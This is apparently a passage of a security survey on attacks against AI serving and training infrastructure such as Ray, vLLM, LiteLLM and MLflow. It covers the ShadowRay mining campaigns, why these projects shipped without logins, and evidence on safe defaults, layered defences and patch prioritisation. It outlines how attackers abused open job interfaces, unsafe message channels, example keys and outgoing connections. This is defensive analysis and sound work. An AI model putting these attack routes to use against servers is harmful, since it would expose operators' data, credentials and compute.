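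Theft may have happened without anyone documenting it. An intruder can copy a file without changing it or slowing the machine, and researchers who read only a dashboard's job history would miss anything the intruder did later through a reverse shell. To detect such copying, investigators would need records of outgoing traffic, which a small laboratory may not keep.

Thieves might also prefer API keys or cryptocurrency mining to model weights for practical reasons. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight, and a thief has to find a buyer or a use for it. An API key is a single line of text that works immediately, and mining makes money without a buyer. These incentives may explain the pattern in the reports, but a competitor or government looking for a particular model would have different ones.

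### How far the reports can be trusted

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. In its report on the second campaign, Oligo recommends the kind of software it sells and states that the campaign did not affect any of its customers. watchTowr helps companies find their exposed systems, and Microsoft sells security products as well as cloud computing. Their commercial interests give them reasons to choose dramatic cases and large estimates, though this does not mean that they invented the attacks.

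Other sources support parts of the record. GitLab and GitHub removed the accounts that Oligo reported, and CISA listed the MLflow flaw as exploited. The mining pools' public rankings showed that the attackers were earning money. In the first campaign, one attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a pool.

The financial estimates are much weaker. Oligo Security valued the machines that might have been compromised in the first campaign at almost a billion dollars. It based this partly on Amazon's rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for the most expensive GPU machine. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate is the value of the equipment within the attackers' reach, not the victims' losses or the attackers' income.

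The report on the second campaign values one large cluster inconsistently, at $4 million a year in the text and more than $3 million in a caption. It also says that the 240 GB of files would expand to petabytes, but even one petabyte would require a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to one, which is implausible for source code and model weights. These errors don't undermine the screenshots of running miners, but they suggest that nobody checked the figures before publication.

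Few of the reports name a victim. Oligo Security refers to medical companies, video-analysis firms and elite universities, and Microsoft does not identify the owners of the three systems it investigated. Naming a victim whose server is still open could attract more attackers. But without names, outsiders can't ask the victims what they lost or tell whether two security companies have counted the same organisation.

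The OECD and MITRE entries on the first ShadowRay campaign make the case easier to find but add no investigation beyond Oligo's, though the amount of news coverage can suggest otherwise. OECD lists nine articles, all published between 26 and 28 March 2024, immediately after Oligo's disclosure. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, a record in a catalogue of attack methods, takes the campaign's dates from the same disclosure.

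Later accounts also change details of the original reports. OECD describes exploitation "across thousands of companies", but Oligo Security had found hundreds of compromised clusters and described thousands of companies and servers as exposed. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the second campaign might have been active since September 2024, and SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* states this as fact. It also describes many servers at start-ups and research organisations as compromised. The original says that many of the *exposed* servers belonged to such organisations, that some were decoys and that attackers had compromised only a portion of the exposed servers.

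Claims about the attackers' use of AI vary in the same way. Lumelsky and Elbaz consider some of the malware likely to be AI-generated because of its structure and unusually thorough comments. Microsoft noticed similar features in the programs it captured but declined to say who or what had written them. Human programmers also write comments, so Microsoft's caution is better supported.

Incident databases are a poor basis for estimating how common these attacks are. The OECD records the first ShadowRay campaign as one incident, although it involved hundreds of clusters. CISA's catalogue has one entry per exploited flaw, however often attackers have used it. An attack through a missing login may not appear there, because the catalogue lists vulnerabilities with CVE numbers and most missing logins have none.

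The reports probably also overrepresent mining. A miner uses a lot of electricity and computing time, connects repeatedly to a known pool and sometimes appears in a public ranking, so investigators have several chances to notice it. Someone who copies a key and disconnects within a minute leaves far less evidence. The owner may find out only from an unexpected bill, and by then the server's logs may no longer show how the thief got in.

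## Project histories and interviews: why systems built in research groups lack basic controls

Ray, whose open job interface let cryptocurrency miners into hundreds of clusters, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. vLLM, SGLang and LMCache also started in universities. The projects' histories partly support one explanation for their weak access control, which is that academics write software to test ideas and companies start using it before anyone has added a login. But companies have also built serving software with the same weaknesses, and some flaws in the university projects were introduced after companies became involved.

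### What the founding papers measured

*Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. Reinforcement learning requires a cluster to start huge numbers of very short tasks, so the researchers concentrated on starting them quickly.

vLLM began as a PhD project in Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, according to the description of Nick Hill's talk *vLLM* (2025). Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that earlier engines reserved enough memory for the longest answer a request might need. As a result, only 20% to 38% of the memory set aside for the KV cache held useful data. vLLM instead allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows, so a GPU can handle more requests at once.

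*SGLang* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and two other universities, introduced an engine that keeps the KV cache after a request finishes and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. LMCache's developers built their cache-sharing tool in May 2024 as a prototype for their own research (Liu, Yao and colleagues, *LMCache*, 2025).

The papers mainly report *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given time.

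| Project | What the paper measured | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | Tasks per second, delays, recovery from machine failures | More than 1.8 million tasks per second on 100 machines |
| vLLM | Request rates, delays, memory use | 2 to 4 times the throughput of earlier systems |
| SGLang | Throughput, delays, cache reuse | Up to 6.4 times the throughput of earlier systems |
| LMCache | Throughput, delays, transfer speeds | Up to 15 times the throughput when combined with vLLM |

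None of the four papers discusses access control in its main text. The vLLM paper describes a web server whose interface extends OpenAI's, but it doesn't explain how the server identifies callers. This omission is only weak evidence about the software, because a paper on memory management has no particular reason to describe authentication.

The four projects are also closely connected. Ion Stoica co-wrote the Ray and vLLM papers. Ying Sheng and Lianmin Zheng co-wrote the vLLM paper and, according to Ant Ling, a company blog for AI developers, are core developers of SGLang. LMCache's team started the design of the interface that connects vLLM to outside caches, and now maintains it with vLLM's developers. The projects' similarities could therefore reflect the habits of one circle of researchers as much as academic work in general. The shared authors also make it less surprising that SGLang's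 developers adapted code from vLLM.

### When the projects organised their security work

Ray had an optional certificate-based mode by 2023, when Bishop Fox tested it. Ray added a simpler token login in November 2025, almost eight years after the Ray paper.

vLLM's official release was in June 2023. In December 2024, one of its maintainers approved a proposal from a developer, russellb (2024), in *Create a vulnerability management team*. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, the team assesses reports, works with the people who submit them, drafts advisories and coordinates the release of fixes. A project can have a login before it has such a team, so this date doesn't show when vLLM added its API key.

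In August 2025 vLLM introduced a policy of telling some organisations about vulnerabilities before announcing them publicly. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, said that only distributors of open-source operating systems could take part at first. A university or company that ran its own vLLM server would have had to wait for the public advisory.

SGLang's security arrangements appear to have been weaker, since its maintainers left Orca's reports unanswered in February 2026, more than two years after the founding paper. How long a project takes to organise its security work therefore varies a good deal, even among projects that began in universities.

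### Rewards for speed

Academics build careers by publishing, and a systems paper needs a measurable improvement over earlier work, which adding a login to an engine doesn't usually produce. The founding papers fit this explanation. Kwon and colleagues presented vLLM at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems. Reviewers accepted their paper and the one by Moritz and colleagues, though neither discusses access control.

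That shows what reviewers would accept, but it doesn't show that they would have marked down a paper that included a login. It is also unclear how much speed a research group would lose by adding security. *A Secure Future for Open-Source Computational Science and Engineering* (2022) lists the effect of security practices on performance among the questions that still need research.

Ray's developers built in *fault tolerance*, which lets a long computation continue after a machine fails, even though it makes the system slightly slower. Users often asked whether AI programs needed it, and Moritz and colleagues answered that they did. It made errors easier to reproduce and let researchers rent cheaper machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. A login would have given the same researchers no comparable benefit in their own experiments. Developers' incentive to add a feature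 may therefore depend on whether it helps them in their own work, and not on speed alone.

Commercial users also asked for speed. LMCache's developers had planned a flexible prototype to test research ideas, but companies wanted an efficient way to store KV caches. The developers then prioritized performance, stability and compatibility over the features that academics needed. Liu, Yao and colleagues say this made LMCache less popular in universities. Oligo Security says "performance is king" across the open-source AI community, including at companies. If researchers and companies both reward speed, publication alone can't explain why university projects lack controls.

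### First users on a trusted cluster

A research group often runs its own software on a cluster that only its members use. A login seems unnecessary there because everyone who can connect already has permission to run code.

This explanation fits Ray particularly well. When a user's program declares a function that other machines may run, Ray automatically sends it to every worker in the cluster. Moritz and colleagues designed Ray to serve models mainly to simulators within the same computation, and said it wasn't meant to replace Clipper, which serves models to outside clients. In their speed test, which ran the client and server on one machine, Ray processed about 6,900 items per second with the larger of two inputs, and Clipper processed 290. Giving every part of the system quick access to every other part is useful on a private cluster, but dangerous if strangers can reach it.

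vLLM's developers had public services in mind from the start. Kwon and colleagues open their paper with the companies racing to offer chatbots and programming assistants. But the people who use such a service reach only its web page. Behind that page, vLLM's central scheduler sends instructions to all the GPU workers at every step, and the researchers may have regarded this traffic as private. That would explain why vLLM has an API key for its main web routes and no login on the channels between its processes.

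LMCache has a central controller that accepts commands to find, move, compress or clear stored caches. Liu, Yao and colleagues write that users and operators can call these commands directly, but don't describe any check on who may do so. The commands meet real needs; a financial company, for example, asked for a way to keep frequently used documents in the cache. Open access to the controller does little harm when one team runs the whole system, but if several customers share it and nothing else restricts access, one customer could clear another's cache and slow down that customer's requests.

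The designs suggest that their authors assumed a trusted cluster, though none of the papers states this. This explanation has better support than the others because Anyscale later defended Ray's missing login on the same grounds.

### Security practices in research software

The largest relevant survey, *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025), examined code repositories rather than developers. It scanned 3,248 research projects on GitHub with OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that checks for good security practices and scores each one from 0 to 10. The projects came from a Dutch research-software directory and from the Journal of Open Source Software, which reviews code before publication, so the sample is probably better than average research code.

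The mean score was 3.5, and some practices were almost absent.

| Practice | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The project has a security policy | 0.27 |
| Someone reviews changes to the code | 1.45 |
| A tool proposes updates to dependencies | 1.45 |
| The project is active | 2.71 |
| The project has no known unfixed vulnerabilities | 7.07 |

The last score is surprisingly high. In 62.8% of the repositories, neither the code nor its dependencies had a known, unfixed vulnerability. The language-model repositories described earlier did much worse, although the two studies used different methods.

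Hegewald and Beyer cite earlier Scorecard scores of 4.82 for JavaScript packages and 4.79 for Python packages, which suggest that research software is worse than other open-source software. But those scores came from an older version of Scorecard, and several of its checks have since become stricter. That change could explain some of the 1.3-point gap, and the two package collections also contain research software. Hegewald and Beyer say a systematic comparison with other software is still needed.

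They are less consistent about the causes. In their discussion, they suggest that developers may lack awareness, knowledge or resources, and call these explanations speculative, but they conclude that the results point to a lack of knowledge. A scan can't establish what a developer knew. For example, someone who works alone may know that GitHub can require a second person to approve each change, but leave the setting off because nobody else is available to do it.

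Interviews could distinguish between these explanations, and Hegewald and Beyer recommend surveying research-software developers. Nobody appears to have published an interview study of the people who built Ray, vLLM, SGLang or LMCache, so their reasons have to be inferred from papers, code and public statements. Scorecard also helps little with open endpoints, because it examines how people develop a program, not whether the finished program requires a login.

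### Maintainers and money

Research projects often lose their developers when a student graduates or a grant ends. Of the repositories that Hegewald and Beyer scanned, 63.5% got no points for maintenance because they were inactive or archived. Nobody is likely to add a login to such software or fix its flaws.

If anything, the four serving projects had the opposite problem. By July 2024, vLLM's maintainers included Berkeley, Anyscale, Amazon's cloud division, IBM, Databricks and several other companies (vLLM, 2024). The project was also joining an open-source foundation so that no single organisation would control it. Berkeley later contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts open-source AI projects.

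Ant Ling records that the investment firm a16z gave a grant in August 2023 to vLLM's core developers Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li, and later supported Sheng and Zheng of SGLang. According to vLLM's project page, a16z intended its grant for open-source development and research. Such a grant keeps a project going but doesn't make anyone responsible for reading vulnerability reports.

vLLM did have people with that responsibility. Sidhpurwala announced the notification policy from a Red Hat address and signed it on behalf of the vLLM security team. Red Hat sells a packaged version of vLLM, so it has a commercial reason to pay for this work. That may be why vLLM had a working process for reports while SGLang, which also had many contributors and large users, apparently did not. The number of active developers seems to matter less than whether somebody's job includes security.

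### Prototypes in production

All four projects had users outside their research groups early on. Ray had several hundred users within about a year of its release, and several companies were running it in production. By the time SGLang's developers wrote their paper, they had deployed it on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models.

vLLM reached the public before its own release. According to vLLM's project page, it had powered Chatbot Arena since mid-April 2023, about two months before the official launch. Zheng and Sheng also co-wrote the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena, so the site's team included people who knew vLLM's code. They could judge which parts to keep away from the public. A hospital that installed the same program a year later would have had to learn this from the manual.

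Organisations adopted these systems quickly. By July 2024, eight of Meta's ten official partners for running Llama 3.1 in real time used vLLM. Oligo Security's list of SGLang adopters, taken from the project's own page, includes xAI, LinkedIn, Oracle's cloud service and several universities. The list doesn't show whether these organisations used SGLang for public services or only tried it, or what protections they added.

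Liu, Yao and colleagues found that many of LMCache's industrial users rely entirely on the official container images and never look closely at the source code. These users may still have reviewed the container's security by testing it from the outside. But the developers' default settings matter a great deal, because many operators will run the software as they receive it.

### Flaws that arrived after the companies

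The known dates of the worst flaws don't fit the explanation that academic habits were the main cause. If they were, the worst flaws should date from a project's university years and decline once companies take over.

LMCache's unsafe channel first appeared in version 0.3.9, in October 2025. The LMCache paper dates from the same month. All eleven of its authors list the company Tensormesh as an affiliation, and only four also list the University of Chicago. By then the project had many industrial users, and its developers described it as ready for production. SGLang's developers added the vulnerable image-generation code in November 2025, almost two years after the project's founding paper.

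Ray's original design had no login. Ray's academic origin may explain that choice, but not why Anyscale, a company, defended it in 2023 and took two more years to add token authentication.

Companies also contribute much of the code in projects that began at universities. LMCache at first supported three places to store caches, one inference engine and one make of processor. About a year later, it also supported eight other storage systems, a second engine and three other types of processor. Industrial partners wrote all of these additions, which made up most of LMCache's connections to other systems.

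### Company projects with the same weaknesses

Ollama, LiteLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Meta's Llama Stack come from companies, but all had missing logins or unsafe message channels like those in the university projects. Hammouchi and Lenzini also describe Probllama, a 2024 flaw in Ollama that let outsiders take over a server, with full administrator rights, if it listened on all network interfaces.

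In Hou and colleagues' samples, Ollama servers also answered outsiders far more often than servers running vLLM, the university project. This is the opposite of what the academic explanation predicts, but it doesn't show that universities build safer engines, because the result depends on operators' choices as well as the software.

Oligo Security's audit suggests a narrower difference, in how projects respond to reports. Meta, NVIDIA and Modular fixed their code more fully than the developers of vLLM and SGLang did. Microsoft, the exception among the companies, left Sarathi-Serve unpatched. It had built Sarathi-Serve as a research framework, so whether an organisation treats software as a product may matter more than whether it is a university. This is only a reasonable guess, based on six projects.

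*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied changes made up to January 2023 in the older machine-learning libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe. Only TensorFlow, which Google developed, published official security advisories. Caffe, which began at Berkeley, published none, but neither did PyTorch, which came from Facebook.

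Lai and colleagues used keyword searches and manual checks to identify 3,049 vulnerabilities. Dividing their counts by the amount of code gives about 1.05 vulnerabilities per thousand lines for Caffe, a university project, and 0.73 for TensorFlow and 0.11 for PyTorch, both company projects. Caffe has the highest rate, but the gap between the two company projects is much larger than the gap between Caffe and TensorFlow. The rates also depend on how clearly developers described their fixes, because the search looked for words such as "overflow" and "crash".

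No published study appears to compare serving projects that began at universities with those that began at companies. A fair comparison would need projects of similar age, popularity and purpose from each group, and would have to record their default settings and how quickly they fixed reported flaws. There may be too few such projects, and those that exist share too much code and too many developers to count as independent cases.

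### Age, pace and intended use

One alternative explanation is that these projects were young, with less time to add controls and fewer people looking for flaws. vLLM's history fits this, since it gained a vulnerability team 18 months after its release, but Ray was one of the oldest of these programs and still had no simple login in 2024.

A second possibility is that the software changes too quickly for anyone to review it properly. Liu, Yao and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 new open-weight models appeared every week in 2025, and engines often have to change how they handle the KV cache to support them. Developers under this pressure have good reason to copy working code from another project. Oligo Security adds that AI coding assistants repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. This explanation applies equally to universities and companies, and it fits the flaws that appeared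 in SGLang and LMCache in late 2025. It doesn't fit Ray and Ollama, whose developers deliberately left out logins.

Ollama and Ray both rely on a trusted network, and their intended use explains this better than their origins do. Ollama came from a company and Ray from a university, but Ollama's developers built it for one person's computer and Ray's built theirs for a private cluster, and neither setting required a login.

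LiteLLM is the main case that this explanation doesn't fit well. Its developers built it for many users, so they could hardly have expected it to run on a single trusted machine. Yet older versions required no login unless the operator set a master key.

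## Before-and-after evidence: what closes open endpoints and speeds up patching

LiteLLM's developers have stopped giving every caller full control of a gateway that has no master key, and Ray's developers are turning on a login that used to be optional. Nobody appears to have measured how either change affected the number of open servers. Older software provides better evidence, because the makers of Jupyter and MongoDB changed unsafe defaults years ago and researchers have counted open servers since.

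### Jupyter's login token

Jupyter Notebook lets people write and run code in a web page, so anyone with access to the server can run any code on it (Project Jupyter, *Security in the Jupyter notebook server*). The program had no login by default until version 4.3, which was released in December 2016 (Project Jupyter, *Security release*, 2016). It now creates a random token when it starts and requires it from every caller. Jupyter passes the token along automatically when it opens the user's browser, so most local users shouldn't have to type anything (Project Jupyter, *Jupyter notebook changelog*).

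Four and a half years later, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, scanned the IPv4 internet for 18 programs that let a caller run code if no login stops them. They sent only requests that read a page, and they counted a server as open if the page offered the dangerous function. These are some of their results:

| Program | Safe by default? | Exposed servers | Open servers | Share open |
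|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker (runs containers) | No | 893 | 657 | 73.6% |
| Hadoop (processes data on clusters) | No | 923 | 556 | 60.2% |
| Zeppelin (a notebook like Jupyter) | No | 1,033 | 82 | 7.9% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Since 2016 | 9,549 | 313 | 3.3% |
| Jenkins (builds and tests software) | Since 2016 | 2,440 | 80 | 3.3% |
| Kubernetes (manages containers) | Yes | 706,235 | 495 | 0.1% |

The percentages exaggerate the effect of defaults. Few people connect Hadoop to the internet, so a small number of careless operators accounts for most of its total. Kubernetes had almost as many open servers as Hadoop, but they were a tiny share of a much larger total. Zeppelin is the fairest comparison for Jupyter because people use both for the same work, and their percentages are 7.9% and 3.3%.

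Comparing old and new versions of Jupyter gives stronger evidence. Karl and colleagues report that very old versions made up less than 5% of the exposed notebook servers but 80% of the open ones. This means about 250 of fewer than 478 old servers were open, or more than half, compared with about 63 of the roughly 9,000 newer servers, or 0.7%.

Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that most of the open notebooks ran releases from shortly *after* the change, which require a login unless someone turns it off. The two statements are consistent only if "very old" includes those releases. In that case, many of the owners had turned the login off, and the contrast is partly between neglected servers and maintained ones. The researchers conclude that changing a default is "effective, but slow". The effect was clearly slow, since hundreds of notebooks were still open in 2021, but its size is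 less certain than the 80% suggests.

### Databases that stopped listening to the network

MongoDB, a widely used database, restricted its default network access but left its login optional. According to its release notes, the official Linux packages have listened only on the local machine by default since version 2.6, and all copies of the program have done so since version 3.6. In May 2017, MongoDB's developers described the second change as a new line of protection against unauthorised access and told users to read a security checklist before reversing it.

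The share of MongoDB servers found open without a login fell from about 85% in August 2015 to 1.5% in January 2026, and the number of open servers fell by about 92%. In 2015 John Matherly, founder of the search engine Shodan, found about 30,000 open MongoDB databases and blamed an old default setting, according to Softpedia's *Old Configuration Error Leaves 30,000 MongoDB Databases Exposed*. That August, the security firm BinaryEdge counted more than 39,000 open databases and some 7,000 that required a login, as SecurityWeek reported. In January 2026 Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers through Shodan, of which about 3,100 were open.

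The new default can't explain all of that. A database that listens only on its own machine doesn't show up in a scan, so the default alone would have reduced the number of exposed servers, but that number more than quadrupled. Most of the operators behind the 2026 figure had connected their databases to the network and also restricted access to them. Percona, which publishes its own version of MongoDB, was unimpressed by the 2017 change because MongoDB's installation packages had already had the safe setting for years.

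Criminals may have done more than the default to change operators' habits. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 56,000 MongoDB servers that January and found that attackers were holding half of them to ransom, usually after deleting the data. An operator who had lost a database that way, or read about it, had a strong reason to set a password. The default probably helped by forcing people to make a decision before they exposed anything, but the counts come from different scanners and can't separate its effect from that of the attacks.

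Anyone who packages the software can undo the safe default. In three months, Morag found 763 images on Docker Hub, a public collection of container images, that set MongoDB to listen on every network interface without a login. Most had few users, but two had more than 15,000 downloads each.

Redis, another database, has not improved in the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015) reported that BinaryEdge had found 35,330 open Redis servers. Ten years later, Wiz's *RediShell* reported about 60,000 open servers out of 330,000 exposed. The official Redis container still required no login by default, and 57% of the cloud environments that Wiz examined installed Redis from a container image. Without a total number of exposed servers for 2015, we can't tell whether the share that were open rose or fell.

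Developers of newer software have repeated the mistake. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of the internet-facing MCP servers it scanned had no authentication. MCP is the standard that connects models to outside tools. Its designers first expected a model and its tools to run on one computer, where the operating system keeps strangers out. They later added web connections, but the usual set-up tool creates a web server with no login. The paper recommends that developers turn authentication on by default, so that operators have to deliberately turn it off.

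### Ray's token after one year

Ray's developers are moving towards that kind of default in stages. Token login was off by default in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, and Saglam wrote in August 2026 that it was still opt-in. The version 2.59 default, which turns it on for local clusters, is therefore at most a few months old.

An operator can still start a cluster by hand without a token in Ray 2.59, but not in 2.61. A machine with token authentication turned off also can't join a 2.61 cluster that has it turned on. According to Ray's token guide, a mismatch never falls back to running without authentication, so a half-finished upgrade leaves the operator with a broken cluster, which is easier to notice than an open one.

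There is no usable count of open Ray clusters from before and after the change. Jupyter's history suggests that old, open clusters will remain for years, because a new default applies only to operators who upgrade. Ray may do somewhat better than Jupyter at keeping new clusters closed, because an operator has to turn off the login on every machine and client. It may do worse if somebody publishes a container image with the login already turned off.

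### The case against mandatory logins

People who run software only on their own computer get little benefit from a login, apart from protection against attacks through the browser, and it can break their tools. Necromuralist (2016), in *How Do You Disable Authentication*, complained within days of Jupyter's change that a text editor could no longer connect to the notebook. The user solved this by going back to an older version of Jupyter, which would also have given up any later security fixes. In *jupyter prompts for password* (2016), a Jupyter developer confirmed that users had filed several complaints since the release. Karl and colleagues found a Stack Overflow question with more than 80,000 views whose accepted answer explains how to remove the password and calls doing so "very unsafe".

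Ray's users have had comparable trouble. Under version 2.59, operators of multi-machine clusters had to create the token, copy it to each machine and turn on authentication there. Anyscale acknowledged that on Kubernetes, the login didn't work with a new tool for viewing past jobs until August 2026. One change also inconveniences operators who followed the old advice to put their own login proxy in front of Ray. If they turn off Ray's token, the 2.61 dashboard rejects requests that still carry the proxy's credentials, so they have to reconfigure the proxy or adopt the token.

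Developers can reduce this friction by handling the token automatically. Ray creates one when a program starts a local cluster, and in version 2.61 its launcher for rented machines copies the token to each machine. The Kubernetes tool also generates and distributes a random token. A safe default also influences people who build on the software. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (2017) describes how managers of a shared MIT cluster designed their Jupyter launcher with the token in mind, mainly because they feared that a later release might stop allowing Jupyter to run without one.

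Anyscale objected in 2023 that a login would make people careless about isolation. The evidence from MongoDB gives this some support, since far more databases were reachable from the internet once most of them had access controls. Morag warns that a single flaw exploitable without a password could expose hundreds of thousands of them at once. But removing the logins would expose those servers now, which is worse than the risk of exposure later. Operators could also take both precautions. Saglam now describes isolation and authentication as complementary, and tells Ray's users to keep the network boundary as tight as their work allows.

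Shared keys are a better reason for doubt. More than a third of the open LiteLLM gateways that Shriki describes used the example key from the manual. Requiring a key would not have closed them; LiteLLM would have had to generate a random key or reject the example. Even with a random key, the whole team shares one secret and has to replace it on every machine when somebody leaves. Since version 2.55, Ray can instead use Kubernetes access roles, which should let an administrator add or remove one person at a time. Teams that don't run Ray on Kubernetes still have to share the token.

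### One deployment, five layers

Operators can add their own protection whatever the developers choose. Suppose a company rents four cloud machines. One runs a LiteLLM gateway that staff use from home, two run vLLM and a Ray cluster, and the fourth runs MLflow. Every program listens on all interfaces, there is no firewall, and the software is several months out of date. Researchers have recorded or demonstrated every attack below.

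Moving everything except the gateway to a private network would stop the most attacks for the least work. Strangers could no longer steal cloud credentials through MLflow's webhooks, send harmful pickle messages to a worker, or submit jobs to Ray, as they did in both ShadowRay campaigns. The LiteLLM gateway break-in that Microsoft investigated could still happen, because the gateway would still face the internet. A malicious web page could also still attack an old copy of Ray on a developer's laptop, since the browser runs on the same machine.

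The company could then put an authenticating proxy in front of the gateway, so that staff have to log in before their requests reach LiteLLM. This would keep out strangers who know the example master key, or who send the meaningless token or malformed header that got past LiteLLM's own checks. Anyone with a valid account or a stolen staff password could still send the kind of requests that corrupted other users' answers in GRIEF's tests.

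Before the San Diego Supercomputer Center built a proxy of this kind for Jupyter, its staff ran a campaign to teach users about encrypted connections, according to *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025). Some users weren't willing to do the work, and the default way of starting a notebook remained the easiest, most popular and least secure. The proxy moved that work from users to the centre.

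The company's two vLLM machines would still accept anything that reached their internal ports from inside the private network. If the connections between them were encrypted and each machine had to prove its identity, an intruder on another office computer could not send pickle messages to the workers or copy Ray's token from the traffic. But an intruder who already controlled one of the two machines would have its keys and could attack the other. Ray could also still distribute malware, which would travel over the same authenticated channels as any other job.

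Limited cloud permissions reduce the damage an intruder can do with stolen credentials. If the MLflow machine's credentials allowed only reading and writing one storage folder, an intruder who obtained them could steal or damage the models in that folder but could not rent more machines or open the company's password store. Ray's default credentials allowed far more than this when Bishop Fox tested them. Narrow permissions would not protect the model providers' keys stored in LiteLLM or stop an intruder from mining cryptocurrency on a machine they had already taken over.

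The last layer blocks outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. It would cut a miner off from its pool and prevent a reverse shell from connecting. It would also stop the redirect version of the MLflow attack, in which the server first contacts a site that the attacker controls. The DNS rebinding version would still work because MLflow connects only to the cloud's internal metadata service. The company would have to restrict access to that service separately.

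Lists of approved destinations also have gaps. The malware in the second ShadowRay campaign fetched its updates from GitLab and GitHub, which many development machines need to reach. The credential-stealing program that InferD recorded was designed to return what it found in the gateway's normal reply, which a block on new outgoing connections would not stop.

These judgments are based on how the attacks worked. No published study appears to compare break-ins at organisations with and without each layer, so nobody can say how many incidents a given layer prevents. Some platforms now add several layers for the operator. Red Hat's policy for Ray, for example, combines network isolation, authenticated traffic and controlled user access. This should help a team without a security specialist, although the description comes from Red Hat, which sells the product.

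### Getting fixes installed

The clearest sign that automatic updates work comes from websites. Karl and colleagues compared the release dates of the software they found, and half of the content management systems were running releases less than about a month old. Most of these systems were WordPress, which updates itself. The median notebook release was about a year and a half old, and half of the control panels were running releases from before September 2019. The comparison is uncontrolled, since website owners differ from people who run notebooks, but the gap is large.

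Model servers are harder to update automatically, since a new version may need a different GPU driver or change a model's answers. Operators could still have a program build and test each new version and leave the final decision to a person. Smaller container images should also help because they contain fewer packages to update. Zhang and colleagues found that most known flaws in machine-learning containers were in unnecessary files, but they did not measure whether smaller containers led anyone to patch sooner.

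Karl and colleagues tested two leading commercial scanners on their 18 decoys, each of which lacked a login or had an unsafe setting. The first scanner reported five decoys as vulnerable and the second reported three. The second took several hours, and attackers broke into some of the decoys before it had finished.

Notifying owners has had disappointing results. The same researchers sent cloud providers lists of their customers' open servers and wrote directly to other owners they could identify. They checked all 4,221 open servers every three hours for four weeks. By the end, 139 (3.2%) were still online but no longer open, 1,823 (43.2%) had gone offline or behind a firewall, and more than half were still open. Attackers may have closed some of the 139 themselves, because completing an unfinished website installation locks everyone else out.

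The study had no comparison group that received no notice, so the 46% that closed can't be attributed to the messages. About 10% closed within the first six hours, probably because they were short-lived test servers or people were finishing an installation. The researchers often couldn't reach an owner because they had an IP address but no email address.

Some owners leave their servers open even after losing their data. Of the 3,100 open MongoDB servers in Morag's count, 1,416 had a ransom note in place of the database. Many of these were probably abandoned or never held anything important. Having the hosting company disconnect such servers is likely to achieve more than sending the owners another warning.

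### Which flaws to fix first

AI is helping both researchers and attackers find flaws much faster. In June 2026, CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* wrote that defenders were already struggling to keep up. An operator who handles alerts in the order they arrive may spend days on flaws that could wait while attackers exploit a more urgent one.

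Lists of exploited flaws, such as CISA's catalogue, are meant to get the dangerous ones fixed first, but so far organisations have not kept up with the catalogue. The same officials cited Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose to 43 days. The catalogue may still be useful, because flaws outside it may have taken even longer to fix.

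In June 2026 CISA replaced its earlier rules with a directive that ranks flaws by four criteria:

- The affected system is reachable from the internet.
- Attackers are already exploiting the flaw.
- An attacker can automate the whole attack.
- A successful attack gives control of the system.

Federal agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must also check whether anyone broke in before the fix. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of the flaws fell into this group, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply with the new deadlines, so there are no results yet.

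The criteria would change the invented company's order of work. A scanner might report a critical flaw in a text editor inside a vLLM container, a request-forgery flaw in an exposed MLflow server and nothing about an open Ray dashboard. The company should close the Ray dashboard, update MLflow the same day and leave the editor, which the server never runs, until the next container rebuild. If it went by severity alone, it might start with the editor.

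Priority lists can include a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack, but the first attempts to exploit marimo and PraisonAI came within ten hours of the advisories. The lists also cover only flaws with CVE numbers, which most missing logins don't have. An operator therefore needs a separate list of every endpoint that outsiders can reach.

### What the law requires and what is only advice

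CISA's directive binds US federal civilian agencies, and CISA (2026) offers the same approach to everyone else as practical help. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a private contractor has to follow the directive only if a contract requires it, though agencies must review their contracts and may add such terms. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, made its matching rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities mandatory for providers by 7 December 2026.

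The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to manufacturers, including companies that sell software in the EU under their own name. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy, and must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents. The reporting rule doesn't cover flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as Ollama's memory leak in its first months.

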